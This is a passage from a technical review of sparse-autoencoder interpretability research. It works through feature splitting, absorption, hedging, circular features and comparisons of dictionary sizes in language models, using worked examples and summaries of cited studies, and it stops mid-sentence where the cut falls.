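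Olah uses a counting argument to show how many more features a layer can store if they never occur together. A layer of m on-off neurons has 2^m possible states. If n features can occur in any combination, they need 2^n states, so the layer can store at most m features. If they never occur together, each needs only one state, so the layer can store up to 2^m. Eleven neurons have 2,048 states, enough for all 2,000 pairs. But a linear readout can't select most pairs from such a dense code, so later layers would need a non-linearity to retrieve them.

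Olah concludes that composition and superposition compete for the same space, although they can be mixed. The additive code can use superposition too, since only two of its 90 features are active at once. The combined code has 22 times as many directions but does not need 22 times the width.

Combined codes make activations vary in more ways. The sums t_i + c_j span at most 89 dimensions, however many neurons there are, while a combined code can use all 512. Neuroscientists have studied a similar effect called mixed selectivity, in which neurons respond to combinations of task variables. Shi and colleagues discuss recordings from the prefrontal cortex in which activity spanned more dimensions than in a simulated population whose neurons each responded to one variable. The extra dimensions make it easier for a linear readout to classify combinations. But a separate theoretical analysis found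 that some kinds of mixing make the individual variables harder to recover.

A model could also combine the two codes, with h_ij = t_i + c_j + r_ij, where r_ij is a correction for a particular pair. A correction would help most when D is large and the pair is common. "The" is among the most common tokens in English, so even a modest correction could be worth storing for it, while a rare token might be represented by the sum alone.

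### Word senses as sums

The idea that several directions add up to one word's vector is older than the work on superposition in transformers. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016), Arora, Li and colleagues studied word embeddings, which give each word a single vector whatever its context. "Tie", for example, can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or a physical act. They found that its vector is approximately

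v_tie ≈ α_1 v_1 + α_2 v_2 + α_3 v_3

Here v_1, v_2 and v_3 are the vectors the three senses would have if each were a separate word, and each weight is the share of the word's occurrences that have that sense. The proof uses a model of text in which a word's vector is a fixed linear function of the average vector of the words around it. For "tie", that average is the weighted average of the corresponding averages for its three senses. A linear function preserves weighted averages, so the vector for "tie" is the weighted average of v_1, v_2 and v_3.

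To test this, the researchers replaced each of a set of random word pairs with one invented word that had both meanings, then learned vectors for the invented words. With 10 pairs, the cosine similarity between the predicted and learned vectors was about 0.9. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary, it was still above 0.7, which is high in a space of 300 dimensions.

They then decomposed all the word vectors with a dictionary of about 2,000 directions, using at most five for each word. The directions for "tie" corresponded to clothing, sports seasons, match scores and electrical wiring, plus a mistaken one for opera singers. Words share these directions, so the one for clothing also helps to represent "blouse" and "trousers".

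This sum includes every sense of "tie", each in proportion to its frequency, whereas the additive code for token and context adds only the context that is present. The result therefore shows that one vector can hold several meanings in superposition, but it doesn't show how an MLP layer represents the meaning that applies in a particular text.

### Neurons for one token in one context

Researchers had found neurons that respond to a token in a particular context before they used sparse autoencoders to look for such features. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained transformers with an activation function in which strong activations suppress weaker ones, which was meant to encourage features to align with single neurons. In early layers they found three neurons for the word "die", one each for German, Dutch and Afrikaans. None responded to the word in the other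 two languages or in English. Other neurons responded to the character "<" in Python code, in chat logs or in web markup.

Many early neurons had the form "token X in language Y". The researchers suggested thinking of them as a family with two parameters, X and Y. People could then use 90 labels to describe even a combined code with 2,000 directions. Bricken and colleagues propose the same simplification for their latents.

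These are the model's own neurons, so no dictionary can have created the combinations. The researchers also saw several cases in which one neuron in a small model seemed to split into several in a larger one. A small model had a neuron for hexadecimal numbers, while a larger one had neurons for individual hexadecimal characters. Another neuron responded to tokens that look English but are German in context, and larger models had separate neurons for particular tokens like these, such as "die". This is better evidence of splitting inside models than the hypothetical neuron for capital letters in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. But the larger models were also deeper, and the researchers did not investigate these cases in detail. They later cautioned that the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly reveal little about its weaker responses.

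"Die" is also an easier case than "the" because the German article and the English verb have little in common. The words that follow them should therefore differ in ways that adding token and context cannot capture. Bricken and colleagues also find it intuitive that a model would represent "die" separately in each language.

### One neuron and four exclusive features

The responses of a single neuron can also be misleading. Before turning to dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues tried to prevent superposition by training models with very sparse activations, in some cases with only one neuron active at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. The earlier example of one on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each with its own next token, shows why.

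The neuron has only two states, so the model can make only two different predictions. If the neuron is on for k of the four features, the best prediction when it is on gives k tokens equal probability. The cross-entropy loss, which language models are trained to minimize, is then ln k. When the neuron is off, the loss is ln(4 − k). For k from 1 to 3, the average is

(k/4) ln k + ((4 − k)/4) ln(4 − k)

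The table compares this with the squared error of the predicted probabilities, summed over the four tokens:

| Features that turn the neuron on | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 | 0.75 |
| One | (3/4) ln 3 ≈ 0.82 | 0.5 |
| Two | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0.5 |

Cross-entropy favours two features over one because an on-off neuron carries the most information when it is on half the time. Squared error favours neither. Bricken and colleagues note that their autoencoders avoid this pressure because they use squared error.

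The neuron that fires on two features does not store them in superposition, because both turn it on in the same way and no decoder could tell them apart.

Suppose the four features are "the" and "a", each in algebra and in machine learning. A neuron that fires on "the" in both contexts looks like a token neuron. If it fires on both words in algebra, it looks like a context neuron. If it fires on "the" in algebra and "a" in machine learning, it looks polysemantic. All three groupings have the same loss, ln 2, because each feature has its own next token. In real text, cases that share a token or a context also tend to share likely next words, which should favour the first two groupings.

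### How additive larger models are

Some evidence from larger models suggests that the current token adds much of the activation, whatever the context. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) compared residual-stream activations in ordinary text with those for single tokens on their own. The two were very similar at every layer of every model tested, and the activation for the text's last token alone was often nearly the closest match.

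High similarity does not establish that the code is additive, because a cosine similarity of 0.9 would leave 19% of the squared length for context and combinations. A better test would average the activation vectors over many passages and then take their difference of differences. If the code is purely additive, the result is the zero vector. Otherwise, any corrections r_ij that do not cancel would remain.

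In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) used the same kind of calculation to test whether the effects of latents add up. They removed the contributions of different subsets of the 16 most active latents on a prompt and measured how the model's output changed. For two latents, they took the output with both, subtracted the output with each one alone, and added the output with neither. The result is zero if everything after the latents' layer is linear apart from a constant.

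In three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, a sum of individual effects often explained most of the variation. For subject-verb agreement in the Mistral model, the sum left about 2% of the variation unexplained in the median prompt, compared with 12% when the researchers replaced the latents' contributions with random rotations of them. But the sum left some variation unexplained in all 57 settings they tested.

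This experiment is about what later layers do with the latents, not whether a latent already combines a token with its context. The distinction matters less in a one-layer model, where the step from the MLP layer to the logits is nearly linear, so nothing after that layer can combine token and context if they are still separate. A deeper model can keep them separate in one layer and combine them in the next, which makes a direction for each pair less necessary in any particular layer.

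## Tests with known features: splits that the method itself creates

If a model represents "the" in algebra by adding a direction for "the" to a direction for algebra, a dictionary may still contain a single latent for "the" in algebra, because one active latent has a smaller sparsity penalty than two. Researchers study when this happens by testing dictionaries on data with known features, and several groups have found that dictionaries split or mix those features in predictable ways.

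### Latents for common combinations

The sparsity penalty applies to each input separately. When two features often occur together, one latent for the combination can replace two and lower the penalty without making the reconstruction worse. A dictionary might therefore learn latents for common combinations instead of the features themselves. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, call this feature composition. Their example is a latent for red triangles that replaces separate latents for red and for triangles.

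Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, work out the smallest case. Two on-off features, A and B, have directions v_A and v_B. A dictionary can have one latent for each, or it can have three latents that are never active together: one for A alone, one for B alone, and one with direction v_A + v_B for both. Suppose the features are independent and each is active on a tenth of inputs:

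| Input | Probability | Active latents, two-latent dictionary | Active latents, three-latent dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0.09 | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 0.09 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0.01 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.20 | 0.19 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly. The average number of active latents is p_A + p_B for the first and p_A + p_B − p_AB for the second, where p_AB is the probability that both features are active. The three-latent dictionary is therefore sparser if the features are ever active together, even by chance.

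A 5% reduction is small, and the third latent might be more useful representing a feature the dictionary lacks. Combining latents helps much more with tokens and contexts, because every position in a text has both. With the 50 tokens and 40 contexts from the earlier example, a dictionary of 90 separate latents always has two active, while a dictionary of 2,000 combined latents has only one. If the directions are perpendicular and have length one, the L1 penalty falls by 29%, from 2 to √2.

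Whether a combined latent is a mistake depends on the data. Suppose a network stores two colours in opposite directions along one axis of a plane and two shapes in opposite directions along the other, and every input has one colour and one shape. If both always have the same strength a, every activation vector lies on a diagonal. Separate latents for colour and shape have activations that add up to 2a, while a single latent along the diagonal needs only √2·a. Dictionaries trained on such data mostly learn the diagonals. It is hard to call this a mistake, because four features that pointed along the diagonals and never occurred together would produce exactly the same activation vectors, and a dictionary is trained only on those vectors.

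This defence is weaker when the two strengths are independent and uniform on [0, 1]. The activations then fill a square evenly, and the original axes can be identified from the data because positions along the colour and shape axes are statistically independent, while positions along the diagonals are not. The penalty is still lower on average for latents along the diagonals. For a point with coordinates a and b, the penalty is |a| + |b| with latents along the axes, which averages 1. Latents along the diagonals reconstruct the same point exactly with a penalty of √2 times the larger of |a| and |b|, which averages 0.94. The latents in trained dictionaries again mostly lie along the diagonals.

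They do not reliably find the axes even when three quarters of the inputs contain only a colour or only a shape. The average penalty is then lower for the axes (0.63) than for the diagonals (0.77), so the failure seems to come from the training rather than the penalty.

### Two clusters and a thousand latents

A latent for red triangles at least corresponds to something in the data. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) constructed a case where most latents correspond to nothing. They took two opposite points in a 100-dimensional space, each at distance 2 from the origin. Each activation vector is one of these points, picked at random, plus noise with variance 1 in every dimension. The vectors form two round clusters, and the only structure in the data is which cluster a vector belongs to.

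The natural dictionary has two latents, one pointing at each centre. Makelov and colleagues searched for the best thresholds and encoder weights for such a dictionary and compared it with one that had 1,000 latents. They drew the larger dictionary's directions at random from the same two clusters and tuned only its overall scale. The larger dictionary still had a lower total loss (reconstruction error plus penalty) at every penalty weight up to about 7. Above that weight, the two-latent dictionary was active on fewer than 2% of the vectors. Since the random directions were not fitted to any sample, more data would not remove the advantage. Trained dictionaries with many latents also ended up using many of them.

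This is less surprising given that the average squared length of a vector is 104, of which the centres contribute only 4. Latents along the line through the centres can account for at most 5 of the 104, 4 from the centres and 1 from noise along that line. The other 99 is noise, and a thousand latents can reconstruct some of it. Many of these latents respond somewhat more often to one cluster than to the other, so a researcher might mistake them for subdivisions of that cluster. How far this applies to language models depends on how much of their activation is similarly unstructured, which nobody knows.

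The same paper reports a comparable split in GPT-2 small. The researchers used prompts such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", which should continue with "Anna". One attribute the model uses in this task is whether the unrepeated name comes first or second. Although this attribute has only two values, dictionaries trained on one attention head's queries (the vectors that help determine where the head attends) spread it over ten or more latents. Each latent was active on a small set of prompts with the same value. These sets hardly overlapped and had no clear meaning.

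These latents could have represented features that the dictionaries missed. Of the 216 names in the data set, the dictionaries had latents for nearly every name in the unrepeated role but never for more than 22 in the repeated role, although the head uses both. The repeated names have slightly shorter vectors, and when the researchers shortened the vectors for the unrepeated names, the dictionaries had latents for more of the repeated names.

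Overfitting does not fully explain the split, because dictionaries trained with other random seeds or other data contained similar latents more often than expected by chance. Makelov and colleagues caution that the attribute may not be part of the sparsest description of the head's activations, in which case the dictionary has not failed. Testing whether the ten latents have different effects on the model could settle this, but Shi and colleagues found no study that does so.

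### Absorption

Some features imply others. For example, the token "short" always begins with S, but most tokens that begin with S are not "short". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed that a sparsity penalty favours absorption in such cases.

Let w₁ be the direction of the general feature (begins with S) and w₂ the direction of the specific one (the word "short"). The directions are perpendicular, with length one, and both features have strength 1 when active. The activation vector h is then w₁ with probability p₁₀, w₁ + w₂ with probability p₁₁, and zero otherwise. Consider a family of dictionaries with two latents, which depends on a number δ between 0 and 1:

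z₁ = ReLU((w₁ − δw₂) · h), with direction w₁

z₂ = ReLU(w₂ · h), with direction w₂ + δw₁

At δ = 0 each latent matches one feature. As δ grows, the specific latent takes over part of the general direction, and the general latent becomes weaker on "short":

| Input | z₁ | z₂ | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 1 | 0 | w₁ |
| w₁ + w₂ | 1 − δ | 1 | (1 − δ)w₁ + w₂ + δw₁ = w₁ + w₂ |

The reconstruction is exact for every δ. The average L1 penalty, leaving out the constant λ, is

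p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

With p₁₁ = 0.1 and p₁₀ = 0.2, it falls from 0.4 at δ = 0 to 0.3 at δ = 1, where the general latent no longer responds to "short".

This calculation flatters absorption. The direction w₂ + δw₁ has length √(1 + δ²), but dictionaries usually keep all directions at length one. With that constraint, the specific latent's activation on "short" rises from 1 to √(1 + δ²), and the penalty becomes

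p₁₁(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)) + p₁₀

| δ | Penalty, free length | Penalty, length one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 0.5 | 0.350 | 0.362 |
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.341 |

About two-fifths of the original drop in the penalty came from the longer direction, but the rest remains, and the penalty still falls at every step. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *C2R* for unit-length directions and features whose strengths vary.

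No dictionary that reconstructs these vectors exactly with unit-length directions can have a penalty below 0.341. A sum of unit vectors, each multiplied by an activation, cannot be longer than the sum of the activations. The activations must therefore add up to at least the length of h, which is 1 for w₁ and √2 for w₁ + w₂. This gives a minimum penalty of 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × √2 ≈ 0.341. The same argument gives a lower bound for any data. A dictionary with a separate latent for every direction that an activation vector takes would reach that bound and reconstruct everything perfectly, whatever the features were, so the penalty itself does not limit splitting.

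However, the bound applies only to exact reconstruction. Training a real dictionary allows some error in return for a lower penalty, and the dictionary has far fewer latents than there are activation vectors. Shi and colleagues note that the derivation covers only one family of dictionaries, so it does not prove that absorption occurs in the best dictionary.

Chanin and colleagues produced absorption in a small test. They trained dictionaries with four latents on four features with perpendicular directions. When the features were independent, the dictionary recovered all of them. When one specific feature could occur only together with a more general one, the general feature's latent did not activate if the specific feature was present, and the specific feature's latent took the sum of the two features' directions. The latents for the two unrelated features remained correct. When the strength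 of the general feature varied a little, absorption was partial. The general latent had an activation of 1.00 when its feature occurred alone and 0.22 when both features occurred at strength 1.

#### The word "short" in Gemma-2-2B

The researchers then looked for the effect in Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters. They asked it for the first letter of a word and examined the residual stream at that word. As a reference, they trained a linear probe to recognize each first letter.

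In a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for an early layer, one latent seems to detect words beginning with S. Its F1 score is 0.81, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. But it does not activate on "short", although the probe detects the S and the model can spell the word. A latent for variants of "short" activates instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but its activation is about five times as strong, so it adds roughly as much of the "begins with S" direction as the main latent does when it is active.

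When the researchers removed this latent's contribution, the model's preference for the correct letter dropped far more than when they removed any other latent's. Removing the latent had almost no effect if they first took the probe's direction out of it. So the model does represent "short" as beginning with S, but this is hard to see in the dictionary because the information is in a latent that appears to be about one word.

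Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds for Gemma-2-2B and some for two other models. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. They think their rates are underestimates, because their measure counts a case only if the general latent is completely inactive and one other latent dominates. Shi and colleagues point out that the rates also depend on hand-set thresholds, with no estimate of false positives, and that the tests cover only first letters. The measure stops working past layer 17, because attention has by then moved the letter information to a later position.

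They also found plain feature splitting, with one latent for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another for a capital "L". They do not consider this necessarily a problem, because the two latents together cover the letter and are easy to find. The exceptions that absorption creates are harder to notice, because the examples that activate a latent most strongly all fit its description, and the missing cases are spread over latents that appear to be about something else.

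A general latent for "the" that has gaps is therefore poor evidence about how the model represents the word. If the latent did not activate on "the" in algebra, the model might still represent "the" there with the same general direction it uses elsewhere.

### Too few latents: hedging

Absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow, but small dictionaries also misrepresent features. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that a dictionary with too few latents mixes correlated features together, which they call hedging.

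With the same two features and probabilities but only one latent, a latent that points along w₁ reconstructs the general feature and misses the specific one, for an average squared error of 0.1. Tilting the latent towards w₂ makes the reconstruction of w₁ alone slightly worse and that of w₁ + w₂ much better. The best direction is 22.5 degrees away from w₁ and has an error of 0.059. The latent then represents neither feature exactly. A stronger sparsity penalty does not prevent this, because the specific feature never occurs without the general one, so tilting towards it does not make the latent active on any additional inputs.

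Chanin and colleagues trained single-latent dictionaries on several versions of this problem. When the specific feature accompanied the general one a fifth of the time, the latent's component along the specific feature was about a quarter as large as its main component. When the features were only correlated, a weak penalty led to hedging and a strong one could prevent it. When the features tended not to occur together, the latent contained a negative amount of the second feature. When they were independent, the latent did not mix them, but the decoder's offset absorbed some of the feature that had no latent.

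| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity penalty | Reconstruction error |
| Latents available | One for each feature | Too few |
| Relation between the features | One implies the other | Any correlation |
| Effect on the general latent | Silent where the specific feature is active | Direction tilted towards the other feature |
| With a larger dictionary | More severe | Less severe |

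To measure hedging in Gemma-2-2B, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continued the training. If the old latents had contained parts of features that now had their own latents, the old latents' directions should shift along those of the new ones. As a baseline, the researchers measured the shift along 64 random directions, and they also continued training a copy without the added latents on the same text. The old latents shifted much more in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer than in larger ones, but some shift remained at 65,536, the largest size tested.

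So the single latent that later splits may be inaccurate too. In a 512-latent dictionary, a latent for "the" in mathematical prose could include parts of other features that are common in such prose. Whether that is an error depends on the model. Shi and colleagues note that a network with too few dimensions can itself merge correlated features, and a dictionary that merges them in the same way describes the network correctly.

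### Features with several dimensions

Everything so far assumes that a feature has one direction, but in some language models the days of the week and the months seem to form circles, and a circle needs two directions. In Mistral-7B, moving an activation around such a circle changes which day or month the model predicts. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved that a dictionary of single directions may have to split such a feature, depending on how many latents can be active at once.

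Suppose the feature can take any value on a circle of radius 1 and only one latent can be active at a time. Each latent reconstructs only the points close to its direction. With N evenly spaced directions, the points farthest from any latent's direction are at an angle of π/N from the nearest one, so their error is sin(π/N). Keeping the error below 0.1 takes 32 latents, and keeping it below 0.01 takes 315. If two latents can be active together, four latents in opposite pairs along two perpendicular axes are enough to reconstruct every point exactly.

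More generally, let a feature have d dimensions and length t, let at most k latents be active, with k smaller than d, and let ε be the largest acceptable error. Dalili and Mahdavi proved that the number of latents must grow at least as fast as

(t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

For a six-dimensional feature, that is the fifth power of t/ε when one latent can be active and the first power when three can. The theorem assumes that the feature varies freely in all its dimensions, at least over some region. If it does, the split follows from the geometry, and no training method could avoid it.

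An L1 penalty gives a second reason to split, which applies even when enough latents can be active. The four latents on perpendicular axes reconstruct the circle exactly, but a point halfway between two of them needs activations that add up to √2, while a latent that pointed straight at it would need only 1. Adding more directions therefore lowers the penalty, though by less and less:

| Evenly spaced latents | Average sum of activations |
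|---|---|
| 4 | 1.273 |
| 8 | 1.055 |
| 32 | 1.003 |

These figures are for the best possible activations at each point, which an encoder with one matrix and a ReLU cannot always compute. Dalili and Mahdavi also assume the best possible activations in their proof that additional directions lower the loss, and they state that the proof does not apply to TopK dictionaries.

In TopK dictionaries trained on invented features, lowering the limit on active latents from 64 to 32 increased the number of latents that accounted for most of a 16-dimensional feature from about 32 to about 647. For a four-dimensional feature, the number stayed near 8. Reconstruction also got worse, so the dictionary did not fully make up for the tighter limit.

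If kinds of text shade into one another, "the" in context might be a continuous feature. Bricken and colleagues considered such features as an alternative to their "true features" conjecture. The geometry does not settle whether a feature is continuous, since Prieto and colleagues produced a circle of months from twelve correlated one-dimensional features.

### What carries over to trained models

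The calculations describe what would lower a dictionary's loss, but training may not find it. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 dictionaries on 256 invented features in 64 dimensions. In most cases, some of the features came in pairs where one implies the other. With only two such features, the exact minimum of the objective merges them. None of the 200 dictionaries merged any pair, and none recovered the full set of features. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but most of their latents pointed well away from any feature, and the fraction of latents active was 10 to 28 times the fraction of features active. Another 3,300 runs with a more common training procedure ended in the same state.

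Plascencia's data are harder than those in the other tests, with an average of up to eight features active at once, and the criteria for a match are strict. The dictionaries were also much less sparse than those researchers use on language models. The result therefore does not contradict the cases where trained dictionaries absorb features, but it shows that an argument about the minimum of the loss needs a separate test on trained dictionaries.

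Absorption has passed such a test, because the intervention on "short" links one latent to the model's spelling. The evidence on hedging is less direct. Old latents in Gemma-2-2B change as hedging predicts, but nobody can confirm that they were wrong before, because the model's true features are unknown. The dictionaries do split the position attribute in GPT-2 small, but what this means for the model is still an open question. For composed latents, the toy results show little more than why a dictionary would combine features, since in a language model it is hard to tell whether the dictionary or the model made a combination.

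The sizes of these effects do not carry over to other settings, because they depend on how often features coincide, how much their strengths vary and how many spare latents there are. The tests therefore cannot show how many of the hundred-odd latents for "the" are artefacts. They do undermine the inference that a latent's presence implies a feature with the same meaning. Showing that the latent for "the" in algebra matches a real feature requires other evidence, such as an effect on the model's predictions that a sum of token and context features could not produce.

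### Training methods meant to reduce splitting

The most widely tested remedy is the Matryoshka dictionary, named after Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann and colleagues order the latents and require the first few thousand to reconstruct the activations alone, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss is the sum of the errors at all these sizes. In the example of "short", suppose the general latent is in the first group and the specific one is not. If the general latent does not activate on "short", the first group's squared error on that word rises from 1 to 2, so absorption now increases the total error.

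This method recovered both the general and the specific features in a test on invented features arranged in a tree, whereas an ordinary dictionary absorbed them. In Gemma-2-2B, a nested dictionary with 65,536 latents, of which 40 were active on average, had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a similar dictionary without nesting. The nested dictionary needed one latent per first letter rather than three. It explained slightly less of the variance in the activations (70% compared with 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

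However, the smallest groups are themselves small dictionaries, so hedging occurs in them too. The requirement that keeps the general latent active on "short" also tilts its direction towards "short". Chanin and colleagues conclude in *Feature Hedging* that nesting reduces one problem but worsens the other. Changing how much each group's error counts improved their latents but eliminated neither problem. Shi and colleagues add that nesting imposes a hierarchy in advance, so finding one in the dictionary does not show that the model uses it.

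Dalili and Mahdavi build their dictionary from small groups of directions instead of single directions. The sparsity limit applies to the number of active groups, so a group can represent a circle and still count only once. In GPT-2, complete absorption of first letters fell to 8.7%, from 21.4% for the best ordinary dictionary in the comparison. The reconstructions preserved slightly less of the model's performance, and short descriptions predicted a group's activity less well than a single latent's.

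Ayonrinde and colleagues propose choosing dictionaries by description length, the number of bits needed to communicate which latents are active and how strongly. A larger dictionary needs fewer active latents, but it takes more bits to specify which ones they are. In their two-feature case, where each feature is independently active with probability 0.1, two separate latents take 0.938 bits per input and three mutually exclusive ones take 0.954, so the sparser dictionary is worse by this measure. If the features coincided on 8% of inputs instead of 1%, the three latents would take 0.685 bits, and splitting would be worthwhile. Description length therefore gives a reason to stop splitting, which the sparsity penalty does not. The researchers tried the method on images of handwritten digits, where the shortest description had latents for pen strokes, while sparser dictionaries had latents for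 whole digits. They did not train dictionaries for a language model this way.

Consistency penalties are calculated over many inputs together. Jin and colleagues pair each latent with the one whose direction is most similar, treat each latent's activations over a batch of inputs as a vector, and add the lengths of the two vectors. Suppose that, of 1,000 inputs, 200 contain only the general feature and 100 contain both features. Without absorption, the lengths are √300 for the general latent and √100 for the specific one, or 27.3 in total. With full absorption, both are √200, for a total of 28.3, so the sum now favours no absorption over full absorption. Partial absorption would still lower the sum, to about 26.1. However, the full penalty multiplies the sum by the squared similarity of the two directions. This makes it zero for perpendicular latents, so it favours no absorption in this example.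 Jin and colleagues report less splitting and absorption with no loss in reconstruction.

The method treats similar directions as a sign of redundancy, which is correct for "short". But in the one-layer model, the latents for base64 letters and base64 digits also have similar directions, even though they predict different next tokens. A penalty of this kind would discourage that split too.

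## Dictionaries of different sizes trained on the same language model

The true features of a language model are unknown, but researchers can still fit dictionaries of several sizes to the same activations and see what the larger ones add. Two studies that did this on models larger than the one-layer transformer reached nearly opposite conclusions. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues concluded in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that no dictionary size yields a model's basic units. Peng and colleagues concluded that dictionaries of every size find some of the basic units, and that larger ones find more.

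### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. They trained eight dictionaries on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, doubling the size each time from 768 latents to 98,304. All eight had the same L1 penalty weight. The average number of active latents stayed between 35 and 44, while the squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14 as the dictionaries grew. They also used two existing dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B.

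To test whether a smaller dictionary was complete, Leask and colleagues copied latents into it from a larger one. Each copied latent activates on the same inputs as before. If it represents something the smaller dictionary missed, the reconstruction error falls, and they call it a novel latent. If the smaller dictionary already represented the same thing, the reconstruction now contains it twice, and they call the copy a reconstruction latent. Reconstructing a component of strength 1 at strength 2 gives a squared error of 1, the same as leaving it out.

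Trying every combination of latents would take too long, so the latents were sorted by direction. A latent counted as novel if its cosine similarity with every direction in the smaller dictionary was below a threshold, which was 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma.

The smallest GPT-2 dictionary has 768 latents, and the next smallest has 1,536. Of those 1,536, 657 were novel, meaning that they did not closely resemble any latent in the smallest dictionary. One novel latent responds to "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smallest dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3. When this latent is active, error is 0.59 higher than at other times for the smallest dictionary and 0.29 higher for the larger one. The other 879 latents each resemble at least one of the 768. Since 879 is more than 768, some latents in the smallest dictionary must be the nearest match for more than one in the larger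 dictionary, as splitting would produce.

Reconstruction latents have to replace their counterparts in the smaller dictionary, not be added alongside them. The researchers linked all pairs above the threshold and swapped each connected group as a whole. Adding novel latents increased the number of active latents, swapping groups reduced it on average, and both steps usually lowered the error. With these two steps, they could move from a dictionary of 768 latents to one of 12,288. In some groups, one latent in the larger dictionary was close to several in the smaller one, which does not fit the usual picture of splitting. A composed latent, like the earlier one for red triangles, would be close to the latents for both its parts.

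There is good evidence that small dictionaries miss information. Shi and colleagues report that adding all the novel latents reduces error by about 10%. The boundary between new information and refinement is much less certain because, as they point out, the similarities form a continuous distribution. A latent with a similarity of exactly 0.7 to its match still has 51% of its squared length outside the match's direction. Such a latent could separate "the" in algebra from "the" in general, a distinction the smaller dictionary lacks, and still count as a refinement.

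### A dictionary of directions

To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second dictionary to rebuild the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 dictionary. This second dictionary, called a meta-SAE, had 2,304 latents, of which about four were active for each direction, and it explained 55% of the variance. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The direction for the Android operating system broke down into parts for mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time.

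The parts also resemble the latents of ordinary small dictionaries. The researchers replaced each part with the most similar latent from such a dictionary, retrained the encoder, and found that reconstruction was only slightly worse. They take this as evidence that latents in large dictionaries are combinations of latents in small ones.

Chance does not explain the 55%, because the best four of 2,304 random directions in 768 dimensions would account for only about 5% of a random direction's squared length. But as Shi and colleagues note, the meta-SAE only rebuilds the weights of another dictionary. This does not show whether the parts are active when the latent is, or whether changing a part changes the model's output.

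A shared part also does not show which unit is more basic. In the earlier example, a hundred separate features have directions with pairwise dot products of 0.8, so a single average direction captures about 80% of each one. A meta-SAE would break each feature down into this shared direction and a remainder, even though the model has no general feature. It would give much the same result if the model did add a general direction to a specific one, so we cannot tell the two cases apart from the dictionary's directions.

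Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose a dictionary size to suit their task. They acknowledge that they studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries, and that neither of their methods identifies the right size or the canonical units, if any exist.

### The atomic theory

Peng and colleagues start from the opposite end. They assume that basic units exist, which they call atoms, and work out what dictionaries of different sizes should then contain. An atom is a feature in the sense used so far, under two further conditions. Every activation vector must be an exact sum of at most K atoms, each with its own direction and a strength that is never negative. And no combination of up to 2K directions may come close to cancelling out:

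‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

Here the columns of A are the atoms' directions, v is any list of strengths with at most 2K nonzero entries, and γ is a fixed positive number. Two different lists of strengths that each use K atoms differ in at most 2K entries, so this condition ensures that they never produce the same vector.

Their main theorem, the recovery principle, is about a dictionary with m latents, too few for all the atoms. Let p_i be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and number the atoms from the most frequent to the rarest. The tail mass T(m) is the combined frequency of all the atoms that would not fit:

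T(m) = p_(m+1) + p_(m+2) + …

The dictionary recovers atom i if

p_i ≥ C · T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on m or on the number of atoms. Recovery means that some latent has nearly the atom's direction and is active on nearly the same inputs. The dictionary need not be the best possible, but its error must be within a constant factor of the minimum.

The proof relies on atoms occurring in different combinations. A dictionary with a low error has to reproduce the space spanned by each set of atoms that commonly occurs together. If one set contains A and B and another contains A and C, the two spaces share only A's direction, so the dictionary must have a latent in that direction. This argument would fail for two atoms that always occurred together, so the theorem requires that, for any two atoms, a minimum share of the inputs containing one do not contain the other. It also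 requires the strengths of the active atoms to vary over their whole range in every combination.

The guarantee is weak in practice. If the frequencies fall off as 1/i², the tail mass beyond m is roughly proportional to 1/m, so the theorem covers at most the first √m atoms, which is 64 for a dictionary of 4,096 latents and 362 for one of 131,072. Peng and colleagues found much better recovery in simulations and suspect that the bound is far from tight.

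#### Parents and children

General and specific features violate the co-occurrence condition, because a specific feature never occurs without its general one. A second theorem covers families of one general feature (the parent) and two specific features (the children), where exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. A dictionary of m latents has room for m/3 families. It recovers a family if that family's frequency exceeds the tail mass of the families beyond the first m/3 by a constant factor. A large enough dictionary should therefore have separate latents for the parent and both children.

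This theorem guarantees only the pattern of activation, and not the directions. For a parent with strength z₁ and direction a₁ and a child with strength z₂ and direction a₂,

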